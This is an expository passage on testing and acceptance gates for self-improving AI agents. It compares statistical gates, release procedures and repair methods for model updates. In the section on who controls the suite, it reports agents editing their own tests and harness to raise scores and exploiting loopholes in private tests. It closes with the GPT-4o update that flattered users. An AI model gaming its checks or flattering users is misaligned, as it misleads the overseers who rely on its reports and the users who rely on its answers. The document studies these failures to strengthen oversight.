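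A test may also become out of date because the operator has deliberately changed what the agent should do. A test of the new behaviour should then replace it. Self-Regression-Test records both the retirement and the replacement. When two tests contradict each other, it keeps the one with the higher severity or, if that doesn't settle it, the one checked against the more recent accepted version of the skill. If neither rule settles the conflict, it suspends both tests and refers them to a person.

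Use changes over time as well, so the suite needs new tests. The table shows how different approaches worked over 1,000 rounds.

| Change to the suite | Coverage of old tasks | Loss on old tasks | Added running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 10.6 points | 11.2% |
| Add tests but remove none | 81% | 8.5 points | 12.6% |
| Rewrite every 10 rounds | 83% | 8.0 points | 12.9% |
| Rewrite every 50 rounds | 86% | 7.3 points | 14.0% |
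| Rewrite after every update | 89% | 6.9 points | 23.5% |

Oddly, rewriting every 10 rounds cost less and covered less than rewriting every 50, so small differences between the schedules may not mean much. But every approach that added tests did better than leaving the suite unchanged.

Rewriting the suite can also drop tests that people still need. With a rewrite every 50 rounds, the final suite covered only 78% of the behaviour groups that the original suite protected. Carrying critical tests over from one suite to the next raised this to 91% and added 0.6 points to the running time.

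New tests can miss behaviour that the agent has already lost. Self-Regression-Test writes new tests only from the current version's runs and discards any that this version fails. This keeps out faulty tests, but it also keeps out tests for behaviour that is already broken. An operator can guard against this by keeping older successful runs and having someone examine any that the current version can't repeat.

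### Who controls the suite

If an agent can edit its own tests, it can raise its score without improving its work. *L3M* (2026) describes a version of this problem in software that comes with computer-checked proofs. An edit that violates a proven guarantee won't build unless it also rewrites the guarantee. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) used a language model to search published runs of five systems for edits that compromised how the systems ran, scored or recorded their work. The model flagged such edits in 18% to 85% of update rounds, depending on the system, though some of these were probably false alarms.

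The agent can still suggest tests or point out ones that seem wrong, but someone else should decide whether to change the suite. In the normal mode of *Infinity Machine* (2026), a self-improving research agent, proposed tests have no effect until a person approves them. People who know what users need are best placed to approve changes. At Anthropic, a dedicated team maintains the testing system, while product teams and subject experts write most of the tests.

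Changes to the suite need testing too. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) suggests scoring the same set of saved candidates with the old tests, the new tests and a protected reference. This shows which decisions would change and whether the new decisions agree better with the reference's independent results. For example, if retiring a test would let through a candidate that the reference rejects, the test is probably worth keeping.

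An agent may be able to exploit loopholes in tests it can't see or edit. *Infinity Machine* keeps its private tests and grading code where the agent can't read or change them, but two of its private test sets had loopholes that the agent could exploit for a full round of updates before the operators fixed them.

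## Deciding whether to accept an update

Different acceptance gates can lead to opposite decisions on the same test results. The table applies five gates to the 200-task example, in which the candidate fixes 20 tasks and breaks 10 of the 140 that the incumbent solves.

| Rule | Result in the example | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The success rate must rise | 75%, up from 70% | Accept |
| Nothing may break | 10 tasks broken | Refuse |
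| At most 5% of solved tasks may break | 10/140 = 7.1% | Refuse |
| Fixes must reliably outnumber losses (paired test, 5% level) | *p* = 0.049 | Accept, barely |
| Fixes must outnumber losses, with each loss counted twice | 20 − 2 × 10 = 0 | Refuse |

A gate that checks only the success rate would also accept a candidate that fixed 41 tasks and broke 40. Forbidding every loss is too strict. If the incumbent solves 40 of the tasks only half the time, as in the earlier example, an identical copy would appear to break about ten tasks, and this rule would almost always reject it. A cap allows some losses, but the decision then depends on the level chosen, and the candidate that fails at 5% would pass at 10%.

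The paired test ignores the 170 tasks on which both versions get the same result. If the candidate were no better than the incumbent, each of the other 30 would be equally likely to be a fix or a loss, like a coin toss. Thirty tosses produce at least 20 heads 4.9% of the time, just under the usual 5% limit. With 19 fixes and the same ten losses, the figure would be 6.8% and the gate would reject the update. Passing the test is evidence that the candidate is better overall, but it doesn't make the ten losses acceptable.

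### How SAGE combines a test, a loss weight and a cap

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, designed a gate for agents that edit their own skill documents. It runs the current and edited versions on the same validation tasks and counts the fixes *w*, the losses *ℓ* and the tasks *n* that the current version solves. The operator chooses a loss weight *λ* of at least 1, a significance level *α* and a cap *τ*. The gate accepts the edit only if all three of these conditions hold:

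- *w* − *λℓ* > 0, so the fixes outweigh the losses.
- *p* < *α*, so the result is unlikely to be luck.
- *ℓ*/*n* ≤ *τ*, so the edit breaks only a limited share of the solved tasks.

The loss weight also enters the test. Suppose a share *q* of the changed tasks are fixes. If each fix counts as 1 and each loss as −*λ*, the average value of a change is *q* − *λ*(1 − *q*), which is positive only when *q* is greater than *λ*/(1 + *λ*). The gate therefore calculates

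*p* is the probability of at least *w* fixes among the *w* + *ℓ* tasks whose outcome changed, if each change is a fix with probability *λ*/(1 + *λ*).

With *λ* = 1, this is the coin-toss test from the table. The paper's printed formula gives the chance of more than *w* fixes. This must be a slip for "at least *w*", because the paper also states that *p* = 1 when no task changes, which is true only for "at least". The difference matters in the 200-task example, where the printed formula gives 0.021 instead of 0.049.

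| Loss weight *λ* | Share of changes that must be fixes | Weighted gain in the example | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10 | 0.049 |
| 1.5 | 60% | 5 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 67% | 0 | 0.58 |

At a weight of *λ* = 1.5, the fixes still outweigh the losses, but the margin could easily be due to chance. If losses count double, a candidate that breaks ten tasks must fix 38 to pass at the 5% level. Raising the weight also makes it harder to accept updates that break nothing. They need five fixes to pass when *λ* = 1 and eight when *λ* = 2.

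The test also distinguishes between updates with the same net gain. With equal weights, 8 fixes and no losses give a *p* of 0.004, while 18 fixes and 10 losses give 0.09.

### What SAGE achieved

Wang and colleagues tested the gate with four language models on five sets of tasks. A program called SkillOpt wrote the edits throughout, and only the gate differed. The usual gate accepted any edit that raised the average validation score. The table shows the range of regression rates across the four models and the average difference in final scores.

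| Tasks | Regression rate, usual gate | Regression rate, SAGE | Higher final score with SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveMath (advanced mathematics) | 27.5–39.4% | 0% | 15.4 points |
| OfficeQA (questions about documents) | 38.7–45.6% | 0% | 12.8 points |
| SpreadsheetBench (spreadsheet work) | 13.5–20.2% | 0% | 2.6 points |
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 2.5–9.6% | 0–5.1% | 6.8 points |
| SearchQA (questions with search results) | 2.4–5.9% | 1.3–3.7% | 6.0 points |

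SAGE had the lower regression rate in 19 of the 20 combinations and tied in the other. Its final scores were 8.73 points higher on average. Comparing the versions task by task produced 6.20 of those points, and the significance test added the other 2.53.

Wang and colleagues argue that SAGE helps most where the usual gate fails most. The results for mathematics and document questions fit that claim, but the spreadsheet results don't. SAGE eliminated sizeable regressions on spreadsheets, yet it gained less there than on the two collections where regressions were rare, so preventing regressions can't fully explain the higher scores. Some of the apparent regressions are also probably due to chance, since running both versions on the same tasks doesn't remove random variation between runs.

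The zeros in the table are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report how many edits each gate accepted. A gate that refused every edit would also have a regression rate of zero. The table of final scores also leaves out the starting skill, so readers can't tell how much of the 8.73 points came from accepting good edits and how much from refusing bad ones.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They tuned *λ*, *α* and *τ* on held-out data, so a new operator would have to tune them again. The gate handles only tasks scored as pass or fail. It also reuses the same validation tasks for every edit, so the significance level limits the risk of a false acceptance in one comparison, not across a series of edits.

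### The Two-Gate rule

In their theory of harness updates, Cai and colleagues start from a different question: how much must a candidate improve on failed tasks to be sure of a gain overall? Let *Z* be the incumbent's failure rate. Let *L* be the candidate's gain on the tasks the incumbent fails, measured as a share of all tasks. Let *δ* be the largest average change that the operator allows on the tasks the incumbent solves. In the worst case, all of that allowed change is loss. Solved tasks make up 1 − *Z* of the total, so they can cost at most (1 − *Z*)*δ*, and

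new success rate − old success rate ≥ *L* − (1 − *Z*)*δ*.

The update is sure to help if *L* exceeds (1 − *Z*)*δ*. The Two-Gate rule accepts a candidate when its measured gain on failed tasks is large enough and its measured change on solved tasks is at most *δ*, with allowances for measurement error.

In the 200-task example, *Z* is 0.3. If the operator sets *δ* at 0.05, the gain on failed tasks must exceed 0.7 × 0.05 = 3.5 points, or seven tasks. The candidate gains 10 points on those tasks, but it fails the rule because it changes 7.1% of the solved tasks, more than the 5% allowed. With *δ* at 0.10, the required gain would rise to 7 points and the candidate would pass, ignoring measurement error. The guaranteed improvement would then be 3 points, while the actual improvement is 5 points.

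This rule becomes impossible to satisfy as an agent improves. Suppose the incumbent solves 190 of the 200 tasks, so that *Z* is 0.05. With *δ* still at 0.05, the required gain is 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75 points of the 5 that remain. A candidate that fixed nine of the ten failures and broke nothing would gain only 4.5 points and fail. Even a perfect candidate would fail if the allowance for measurement error reached a quarter of a point. Measuring a 5% failure rate that precisely would take about 29,000 independent runs.

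The rule penalizes every candidate for the full loss it might have caused. To fix this, Cai and colleagues propose Measured-margin validation, which penalizes each candidate for the loss it did cause. The gate estimates the average fall in success on solved tasks, ignoring any rises, and subtracts it from the gain on failed tasks. It still limits how large that fall can be. The candidate with nine fixes and no losses would now have an estimated gain of 4.5 points, and would pass if the allowance for error were smaller than that.

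Testing still takes more runs as the agent's success rate approaches 100%. If *u* is the gap between that rate and 100%, no update can gain more than *u*, so the test has to detect smaller improvements as *u* shrinks. Cai and colleagues prove that in the worst case the number of runs must grow at least in proportion to 1/*u*. In the test design they analyse, the number of tasks and the number of runs per task each grow roughly with 1/*u*², so halving the gap would roughly quadruple both, for about 16 times as many runs in all.

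### Small losses that add up

A gate that compares each candidate only with the current version can let small losses add up to a large one. Suppose an agent accepts 20 updates, each of which breaks 2% of the remaining tasks that the original version solved. Every update passes a 5% cap on regressions, but because 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67, only about 93 of the 140 tasks in the example would still work. The success rate could still have risen at every step, as long as each update fixed more tasks than it broke.

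Also comparing each candidate with a fixed early version would stop this gradual decline. If the same 5% cap applied to the total loss, the gate would reject the third update because it would bring that loss to 5.9%.

PRECEPT, a system by Guo and colleagues, teaches coding agents to write secure code by revising a library of coding principles that the agent reads. It accepts a revised library only if the agent's rate of working code is at most three percentage points lower than with no library. After 14 to 17 accepted revisions, each of the three agents wrote working code on unseen tasks at least as often as it had without the library.

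A floor can refuse an update only when the loss is clearly too large, or accept one only when the loss is clearly small enough. Let *d* be the measured change from the original agent, in points, and *s* its standard error. PRECEPT takes the first approach and refuses a revision if *d* + 1.645*s* is below −3. A conventional non-inferiority test, as in drug trials, takes the second and would accept a revision only if *d* − 1.645*s* were above −3. A revision with a measured loss of 5 points and a standard error of 2 passes PRECEPT's floor but fails the conventional test. The conventional test would also refuse a revision with no measured loss at the same standard error, so it needs more runs.

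Any floor also covers only the work that the tests sample. On a second collection of tasks in five programming languages, the libraries lowered the share of working code by more than three percentage points. The library that PRECEPT had learned from Python tasks alone did the most damage in C, C++ and JavaScript. An average can also hide a loss that affects only some runs. One learned principle was to fill in text templates with a Python function that misreads double braces. Runs that opened this principle failed their functional tests 72% of the time, compared with 33% for other runs.

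A comparison with the original version cannot replace a comparison with the latest one either. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the agent that lost 13 points on incomplete requests still finished above its starting point, so a rule that only required it to match the original version's score would have allowed the whole loss. To protect both old and recent abilities, an operator can list every task that any accepted version has solved reliably and count how many of them the updated agent no longer does.

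Mistaken acceptances accumulate too. A gate that tests 20 candidates no better than the incumbent, each with a 5% chance of passing, has a 64% chance of accepting at least one. To keep the risk for the whole series at 5%, the operator could limit each candidate's chance of passing by mistake to 0.25%. A candidate that breaks nothing would then need nine fixes to pass instead of five. Cai and colleagues prove that the gains their rule guarantees add up over a series of updates, but only if the combined error risk of all the steps stays within the chosen limit. The operator also has to collect new reference results after each acceptance, because the next candidate will be compared with the newly accepted agent.

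### The optimizer's curse

The best of several noisy scores is usually too high, because it is partly the result of luck. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse, or the winner's curse. In the 200-task example, the gain has a standard error of 2.7 points. If an agent proposed 16 candidates that were all exactly as good as the incumbent, and their errors were independent, the highest-scoring one would appear 4.8 points better on average, almost the whole gain in the example.

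In practice, the candidates share some of the error because they are all compared with the same incumbent on the same tasks. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) found that about half of the error variance was specific to each candidate, which would reduce the illusory gain to about 3.4 points.

Hu and Tang had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for classifying questions, identifying what bank customers wanted and solving school maths problems. In each of 20 rounds, the model wrote four new versions, and the system kept the best one if it beat the current one on a fixed set of selection tasks. The researchers then tested the final version on 600 tasks not used in selection. With 16 selection tasks, the final version scored 13 to 20 points higher on those tasks than on the unseen ones. With 256, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

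Illusory gains matter most when there is little room for real improvement. When loops started from instructions that already worked well and used 16 tasks for selection, the reported gains were 12.5 points on one kind of task and 14.1 on another. On unseen tasks, accuracy fell by 2.2 points on the first kind and didn't change on the second.

Larger agent systems show a similar gap. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark in which language models improve an agent's harness. In 115 of 162 runs, the final version's test score was lower than the best validation score from the search. Differences between the validation and test tasks could account for some of the gap.

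The remedy is to score the winner on tasks that weren't used to choose it. Hu and Tang ran the starting version and the current one on 64 such tasks, which took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number the loop used. This removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. That is still too much error to measure a gain of a few points, which would take a few hundred tasks. Once an operator has used a set of tasks to accept or reject several candidates, they have become selection tasks, and the next decision needs new ones.

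### Strict and permissive gates

Researchers disagree on whether stricter gates produce better agents. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposes a strict gate that works like a series of bets. The gate starts with a balance of 1 and bets half of it on each task where the old and new versions get different results. A fix multiplies the balance by 1.5, and a regression halves it. The gate accepts the update as soon as the balance reaches 20.

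If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the bets are at best fair, so the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however often the operator checks. A candidate that starts with eight straight fixes passes. In the 200-task example, the stake ends at 1.5²⁰ × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 3.2, so the candidate would fail unless enough early fixes had already brought the stake to 20.

ZayxShawn tested this gate, PACE, on small models that edited their own prompts. When one large improvement was available, a permissive gate that allowed every rise in the score accepted three or more changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them did not help on fresh tasks. PACE accepted only the real improvement. When no real improvement was available, the permissive gate accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, while PACE accepted fewer than one. When the available gain was smaller, PACE's caution limited it to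 14 of a possible 18 points.

Hu and Tang found the opposite over whole runs, where none of the stricter gates they tested reliably beat accepting every rise in the score. On question classification, a paired test at the 5% level ended 7.4 points behind that baseline for one model and 12.3 points behind for another. With only 16 selection tasks, a candidate has to fix at least five to pass such a test, or seven if it breaks one, so the test rejects many useful updates. They suggest that the permissive gate may also become stricter by itself, because an incumbent with a lucky score is hard to beat.

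Hu and Tang's result deserves more weight than SAGE's on whether strict gates speed up improvement. They fixed their hypotheses in advance and ran each setting eight times, whereas the SAGE tables give single figures without a measure of uncertainty. But Hu and Tang measured accuracy, not how many earlier successes the agent kept. A strict gate could still be worth having for people who depend on those successes, even if the agent learns more slowly.

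Cai and colleagues' experiment shows that a strict gate can block many real improvements. An agent wrote 288 candidate changes to the code around a model that solves data-science problems. The gate accepted only two, but when the researchers later ran the candidates three times on separate tasks, about a third appeared to meet the target for improvement and stability. One refused candidate had an estimated gain of 14.6 points on failed tasks, but the lower end of its confidence range was 3.8, short of the required 5. Fresh runs on the separate tasks supported an overall gain of at least 5.6 points for that candidate. The gate had used only 48 validation tasks, too few to establish most of the real improvements.

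More testing would make it possible to accept more good updates without accepting more bad ones, but it takes time and money. In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026), a single search for a better coding agent took 8,496 or 9,280 checked attempts at short programming exercises, depending on the benchmark, before the final test on held-out problems. If each attempt cost $5, the lower figure would come to about $42,000. The household agent that Fan and colleagues studied took 7.7 hours on one graphics processor to find and check the only edit it kept.

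PRECEPT takes a middle course. A revision can count as a gain if its measured benefit is more than half a standard error. A useless revision would pass that threshold about 31% of the time on any one measure. Guo and colleagues accept some useless revisions in exchange for faster progress, and rely on the floor to limit the damage. In a 20-step trial without the acceptance rule, the system kept 19 revisions instead of 7, and 90.0% of the working code was secure instead of 96.4%. Each version of the trial ran only once, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

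An operator can likewise require strong evidence that an update preserves old behaviour but weaker evidence that it improves anything. Accepting a useless change to a prompt does little harm if users' tasks still work. The operator would then use most of the testing budget on the tasks people rely on, where mistakenly accepting an update does the most harm.

### Failures that no gain should buy

If a failure has a finite loss weight, enough improvements elsewhere can outweigh it. If an unauthorised payment counted as 100 ordinary losses, a candidate that introduced one and corrected 101 misspelt chart labels would still have a lower total loss. Caps on the average have the same weakness. A 5% cap allows the candidate in the 200-task example to break seven tasks, and all seven could be payments that need approval. Cai and colleagues' guarantees also concern average performance, so they don't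 protect any particular task.

The operator needs a separate list of serious failures that block an update even if it improves other results. The list might include spending money without approval, deleting files the user wanted to keep, or revealing private data. One apparent failure should stop the update while someone reads the record and reruns the test, since the grader may be wrong. Even 300 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 1%, according to the rule of three.

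The same list has to apply to the current version, because rejecting every candidate can leave an unsafe version in use, as happened in Zhang, Wang and colleagues' permission experiment.

### Who sets the thresholds

Wang and colleagues tuned their gate's settings to produce the highest score, which does not account for how losses affect users. A loss weight should reflect that harm. In the earlier monthly example, each broken task took 216 minutes of users' time and each fixed task saved them 30, which implies a weight of 216/30 = 7.2. At that weight, the candidate's 20 fixes and ten losses come to 20 − 72 = −52, so the operator would refuse it by a wide margin.

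Developers who advertise a success rate have a reason to prefer a lower weight on regressions, and so does an agent rewarded for accepted updates. People who know the users' work should therefore choose the weight, the caps and the list of unacceptable failures before anyone sees the candidate's results. They should also decide which changes can pass the gate without human approval.

Medical device regulation offers a working model for approving updates in advance. McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices* explains that manufacturers in the United States generally need a new review from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when a software change could significantly alter a device's safety or effectiveness. Repeated reviews would be slow for a device that learns. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA instead authorises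 a set of future changes as part of the original application, and the manufacturer can make them without applying again. Ropes & Gray (2024) reported the final guidance in December 2024, and FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is a later edition.

According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan should contain the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. The operator of a self-updating agent could write a similar document. It might allow the agent to change its notes and its travel-booking skill, but not its permission checks or its own tests. It would specify the tests, the number of runs, the maximum losses allowed relative to both the latest and the original version, and who would be harmed if a bad update were accepted.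 Any change outside the plan would need a person's approval.

The approach suits narrow agents better than open-ended ones. A manufacturer can describe in advance how it will retrain a device on new scans, but nobody can list every edit an open-ended agent might make to its own code. A plan can still limit which files such an agent may change and specify the tests every edit must pass. Regulators are still working on similar problems. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalised principles for other countries that want to adopt these plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. In August 2026, FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, including how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

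## Repairing rejected updates and releasing accepted ones

An acceptance gate sometimes rejects a candidate whose improvements are worth keeping. In the 200-task example, the candidate fails a 5% cap on regressions because it breaks ten of the 140 tasks that the incumbent solves. Restoring three of those ten while keeping all 20 fixes would lower the regression rate to 7/140 = 5% and let the candidate pass. How to restore them depends on whether the update changed the model's weights or its harness.

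### Penalising new errors in training

Bansal and colleagues proposed adding a penalty for new errors to ordinary training, which ignores what the old model got right. As Martinez and colleagues explain, the new model then minimises

*L* + *λD*,

where *L* is the ordinary training error, *D* is the error on examples that the old model got right, and *λ* is the weight of the penalty. An error on one of those examples counts 1 + *λ* times, and any other error counts once.

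Suppose a developer can train either of two candidates for the 200 tasks. The first fails 50 tasks, ten of them newly broken, and the second fails 55, with two newly broken. Without the penalty, training favours the first. With *λ* = 1, the totals are 50 + 10 = 60 and 55 + 2 = 57, so training favours the second. With the second candidate, users would lose eight fewer of the tasks that used to work, but the overall success rate would be 72.5% instead of 75%.

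Bansal and colleagues tried the penalty on the three prediction problems described earlier. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* reports that developers could make an update more compatible without losing much accuracy, but that pushing compatibility further can reduce accuracy too much. Martinez and colleagues suggest easing this trade-off by adapting the penalty to individual users.

### Training the new model to imitate the old one

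In distillation, one model learns to reproduce both the correct answers and another model's probabilities. Yan and colleagues' focal distillation gives more weight to examples that the old model got right, because copying the old model on every example would also preserve its mistakes.

Ricci and colleagues tested a different repair, margin-preserving training, on image classifiers that learn additional categories. To stop the new categories from shrinking the old ones' lead over their rivals, they add a constant *k* to the score of every new category during training. For an image with correct category *y* and scores *zᵢ*, the training error is

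−log [exp(*z_y* + Δ*_y*) / Σ exp(*zᵢ* + Δ*ᵢ*)],

where Δ*ᵢ* is *k* for new categories and 0 for old ones. This head start forces the model to score an old category especially high before it can win. Ricci and colleagues remove the head start when the model goes into use, which leaves the old categories with a larger lead.

On its own, this would make the model worse at recognising the new categories. The model is therefore also trained to match the old model where it is right about old categories, and an ordinarily trained new model where it is right about new ones. The developer has to train that ordinary model too, which takes more compute.

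### Averaging the old and new weights

Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, found a much simpler repair. They started from the old model, trained it further on the old and new data together, and then mixed the two sets of weights:

*θ* = *αθ*_old + (1 − *α*)*θ*_new.

If a weight is 0.2 in the old model and 0.6 in the new one, setting *α* to 0.25 gives 0.5. A higher *α* preserves more of the old behaviour but eventually loses the improvement.

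The researchers tested this on classifiers for voice-assistant requests, bank customers' questions and news articles, with updates that added either more examples or new categories. In all but one experiment, some value of *α* kept the accuracy of ordinary retraining while significantly reducing negative flips. The best reduction was about threefold. The mixed model takes no more computation to run than the new one, and a developer can try several values of *α* without retraining. But the two models must have the same structure, so the method can't help when an operator switches to a differently built model.

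### How MUSCLE chooses which model to imitate

Echterhoff and colleagues designed MUSCLE for language models that have a separate adapter (a small set of extra weights) for each kind of task. When developers replace the underlying model, they have to retrain every adapter, and the retrained adapters fail some cases that the old ones got right.

MUSCLE starts from the retrained adapter and trains it further on the same task. At each token (a word or word fragment) in the training text, it checks whether the model being trained ranks the correct token first. If it does, training moves the model's probabilities towards those of the ordinary new model; otherwise, it moves them towards those of the old model.

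This rule can lead the model to copy an old mistake, but Echterhoff and colleagues accept that because users may have learned to cope with familiar errors. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, the rule cut negative flips by 34% when Llama 2 replaced Llama 1, compared with 26% for imitating the old model everywhere and 20% for imitating it only where it was right.

The table compares ordinary updates with repaired ones. "Broken" is the negative flip rate, measured over all test cases or, in the ImageNet rows, over all test images from old categories.

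| Repair and update | Broken, ordinary update | Broken, repaired | Accuracy, ordinary update | Accuracy, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focal distillation, version 1 (ImageNet, new categories) | 9.15% | 8.09% | 67.1% | 67.3% |
| Focal distillation, version 2 (same update) | 9.15% | 7.55% | 67.1% | 65.3% |
| Margin-preserving training (same update) | 9.15% | 6.09% | 67.1% | 67.2% |
| MUSCLE (Llama 1 to 2, choosing how a text continues) | 10.27% | 6.10% | 72.9% | 79.5% |
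| MUSCLE (Phi 1.5 to 2, same test) | 3.09% | 3.33% | 78.0% | 77.9% |
| MUSCLE (Phi 1 to 1.5, school maths) | 2.01% | 1.97% | 30.0% | 27.0% |

Margin-preserving training cut the error rate on old categories from 28.4% to 24.7% but hardly changed the overall rate, so the repaired model must have made more mistakes on the new categories.

MUSCLE's best result, a 41% cut in negative flips, came with a 6.6-point gain in accuracy. More than half of that cut would be expected from the higher accuracy alone. Measured by Yan and colleagues' relative rate, which adjusts for accuracy, the reduction is about 21%. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest that accuracy rose because the adapter combined knowledge from both versions.

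MUSCLE's results were mixed when the new model was much better than the old one. On the multiple-choice tests, it hardly changed the number of negative flips when one Phi model replaced another, and once raised it slightly. On school maths, it cut negative flips by 29% and raised accuracy by 2.5 points when Phi 2 replaced Phi 1.5, although Phi 2 was already far ahead (48% against 30%). But Phi 1 solved only 3.4% of the maths problems, so it had little worth imitating. When Phi 1.5 replaced it, the repair lowered accuracy by three points and barely improved compatibility. The method suits frequent small updates better, though it can't yet handle a new model that splits text into tokens differently.

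None of these experiments tested agents. The repairs also require examples with known answers and access to the model's weights, so an operator who rents a closed model usually has to change the harness instead.

### Narrowing a harness edit

A harness edit often breaks tasks because it applies too widely. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the check that rejected changes to source code was useful for writing tests but reduced bug-fixing success to zero. Applying it only to test-writing tasks would have avoided that loss.

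How well this works depends on the condition that switches the edit on. In the 200-task example, suppose the condition holds for a share *h* of the 20 tasks the edit fixes and a share *f* of the 10 it breaks. The narrowed candidate then fixes 20*h* tasks and breaks 10*f*.

| Condition | *h* | *f* | Fixed | Broken | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit always on | 100% | 100% | 20 | 10 | 150 |
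| Accurate condition | 90% | 10% | 18 | 1 | 157 |
| Rough condition | 60% | 40% | 12 | 4 | 148 |
| Random half of tasks | 50% | 50% | 10 | 5 | 145 |

Even a random condition would bring the regression rate below the 5% cap, because the agent would use the edit less often. The operator therefore has to check that the narrowed edit is still an improvement.

The condition should test the feature that makes the new behaviour appropriate. For Chen and colleagues' agent, checking whether a request supplies every detail the tool requires would separate complete requests from incomplete ones. Matching requests by similarity would not have helped, because the two kinds looked almost the same.

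An operator can also limit which parts of the harness an edit touches. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which each edit comes with a list of the parts it changes. The system compares the harness before and after the edit, records what happens while the edit runs, and rejects the edit if it changed anything not on the list. In a test, the system caught every omission in 300 incomplete lists and raised no false alarms on 300 complete ones. This check shows which parts an edit changed, but not whether the change in behaviour was good.

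### Returning failed tests to the proposer

Self-Regression-Test returns failed tests to the model that wrote the edit, so the model can keep the useful part and restore what it broke. Sah and colleagues measured how much such feedback helps with a related task, repairing the instructions for undoing an edit. They deliberately damaged these instructions for 120 useful edits and gave the model up to four attempts at each repair.

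| What the model received | Repaired, of 120 |
|---|---|
| No feedback, a fresh attempt each time | 4 |
| General feedback | 104 |
| The raw record of the failed checks | 101 |
| The type of fault | 114 |
| Advice on how to fix it | 117 |

Any feedback was far better than none, and the kind of feedback made little difference. But the researchers knew that every fault they tested had a solution. Showing a model the same failures again won't help if it can't make the right repair with the operations it has.

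### Sending risky cases to the old version

Another option is to accept the candidate but let the incumbent handle the cases that the update is likely to break. This requires recognising those cases without knowing the right answer. Sheng and Lu looked for a way to do this across six pairs of models and six benchmarks, two each for multiple-choice questions, maths and programming.

The signal that best predicted negative flips depended on the task and the update. Combining several comparisons between the two models rarely did better than the best one alone.

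A signal could even reverse. The multiple-choice answers that went from right to wrong after an update were usually ones the old model was unsure of, but when Llama 3 replaced the much weaker Llama 2, they tended to be ones Llama 2 was confident in.

Regressions are also harder to predict in real use, where nobody knows in advance which questions the old model would answer correctly. On difficult multiple-choice questions that the old model had answered correctly, the new model was less confident on a randomly chosen question it got wrong than on one it still got right 82% to 85% of the time. When the comparison included all questions, the figure dropped to between 59% and 63%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The new model's low-confidence answers are likely to be wrong, but the old model often gets those questions wrong too.

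Sheng and Lu then simulated sending the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model. In the three comparisons they describe, the better signal caught between 29% and 40% of the negative flips. Only one comparison showed a clear overall gain, of 1.8 percentage points, or about three of 164 programming problems. They picked the signals after seeing the results, so an operator choosing one in advance would probably do worse.

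Fallback often gains little because it also loses some of the update's fixes. In the 200-task example, sending a random 10% of tasks to the incumbent would recover one broken task and lose two fixed ones on average. To recover more tasks than it loses, fallback needs a signal that selects broken tasks at more than twice the rate of fixed ones.

Routing by kind of task can be easier. If all ten broken tasks are travel bookings and none of the 20 fixes are, sending every booking to the incumbent would raise the number of tasks solved from 150 to 160. The operator would have to maintain both versions and keep their memories and files separate, so that neither overwrites what the other relies on.

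### Releasing an accepted update

Tests before release can't cover everything that users do, so the operator needs to limit the damage if something was missed. A cautious release has five steps:

1. Run the candidate beside the incumbent on copies of real requests. Users receive only the incumbent's work, and the candidate's payments and messages go to simulated services.
2. Give the candidate to a small share of users, and keep each of them on the same version so that they can learn where it is reliable.
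3. Watch a list of named behaviours, such as asking before a payment, with limits set in advance for stopping the release.
4. Increase the share in stages, and keep the incumbent ready to take over.
5. Tell users which kinds of task have changed before the candidate reaches them.

The first step protects users, but it can't show what would happen after the candidate takes a different action from the incumbent, because the real customer or website doesn't respond to the candidate's action. From that point on, the operator has to simulate the responses or wait for the second step.

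The length of each stage should depend on how many relevant cases it includes. Suppose people use an agent 10,000 times a day and 1% of those uses go to the candidate. A fault that appears in one use out of 100 has a 95% chance of showing up at least once in 300 uses, which takes three days. If the fault affects only bookings, which make up 5% of use, and appears in one booking out of 100, reaching the same chance takes 60 days. Raising the candidate's share to 10% would shorten that to six days but expose ten times as many users.

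### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The list of named behaviours matters because users' overall approval can rise while an important behaviour gets worse. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

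OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release the update. OpenAI normally runs automated tests and safety tests, has experts try the model, and then gives it to a small number of users. The automated tests generally looked good, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the positive results over the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

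The user trial was poorly suited to catching this fault because it relied partly on the same kind of rating that may have contributed to it. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training rewards, and OpenAI believes this helped make the model too agreeable. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, those ratings will encourage flattery in training and then make the more flattering model look like an improvement in the trial.

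OpenAI had also tested several changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that the changes may have made the model sycophantic when combined. An operator who accepts several harmless-looking edits to an agent should test the combined version before releasing it.

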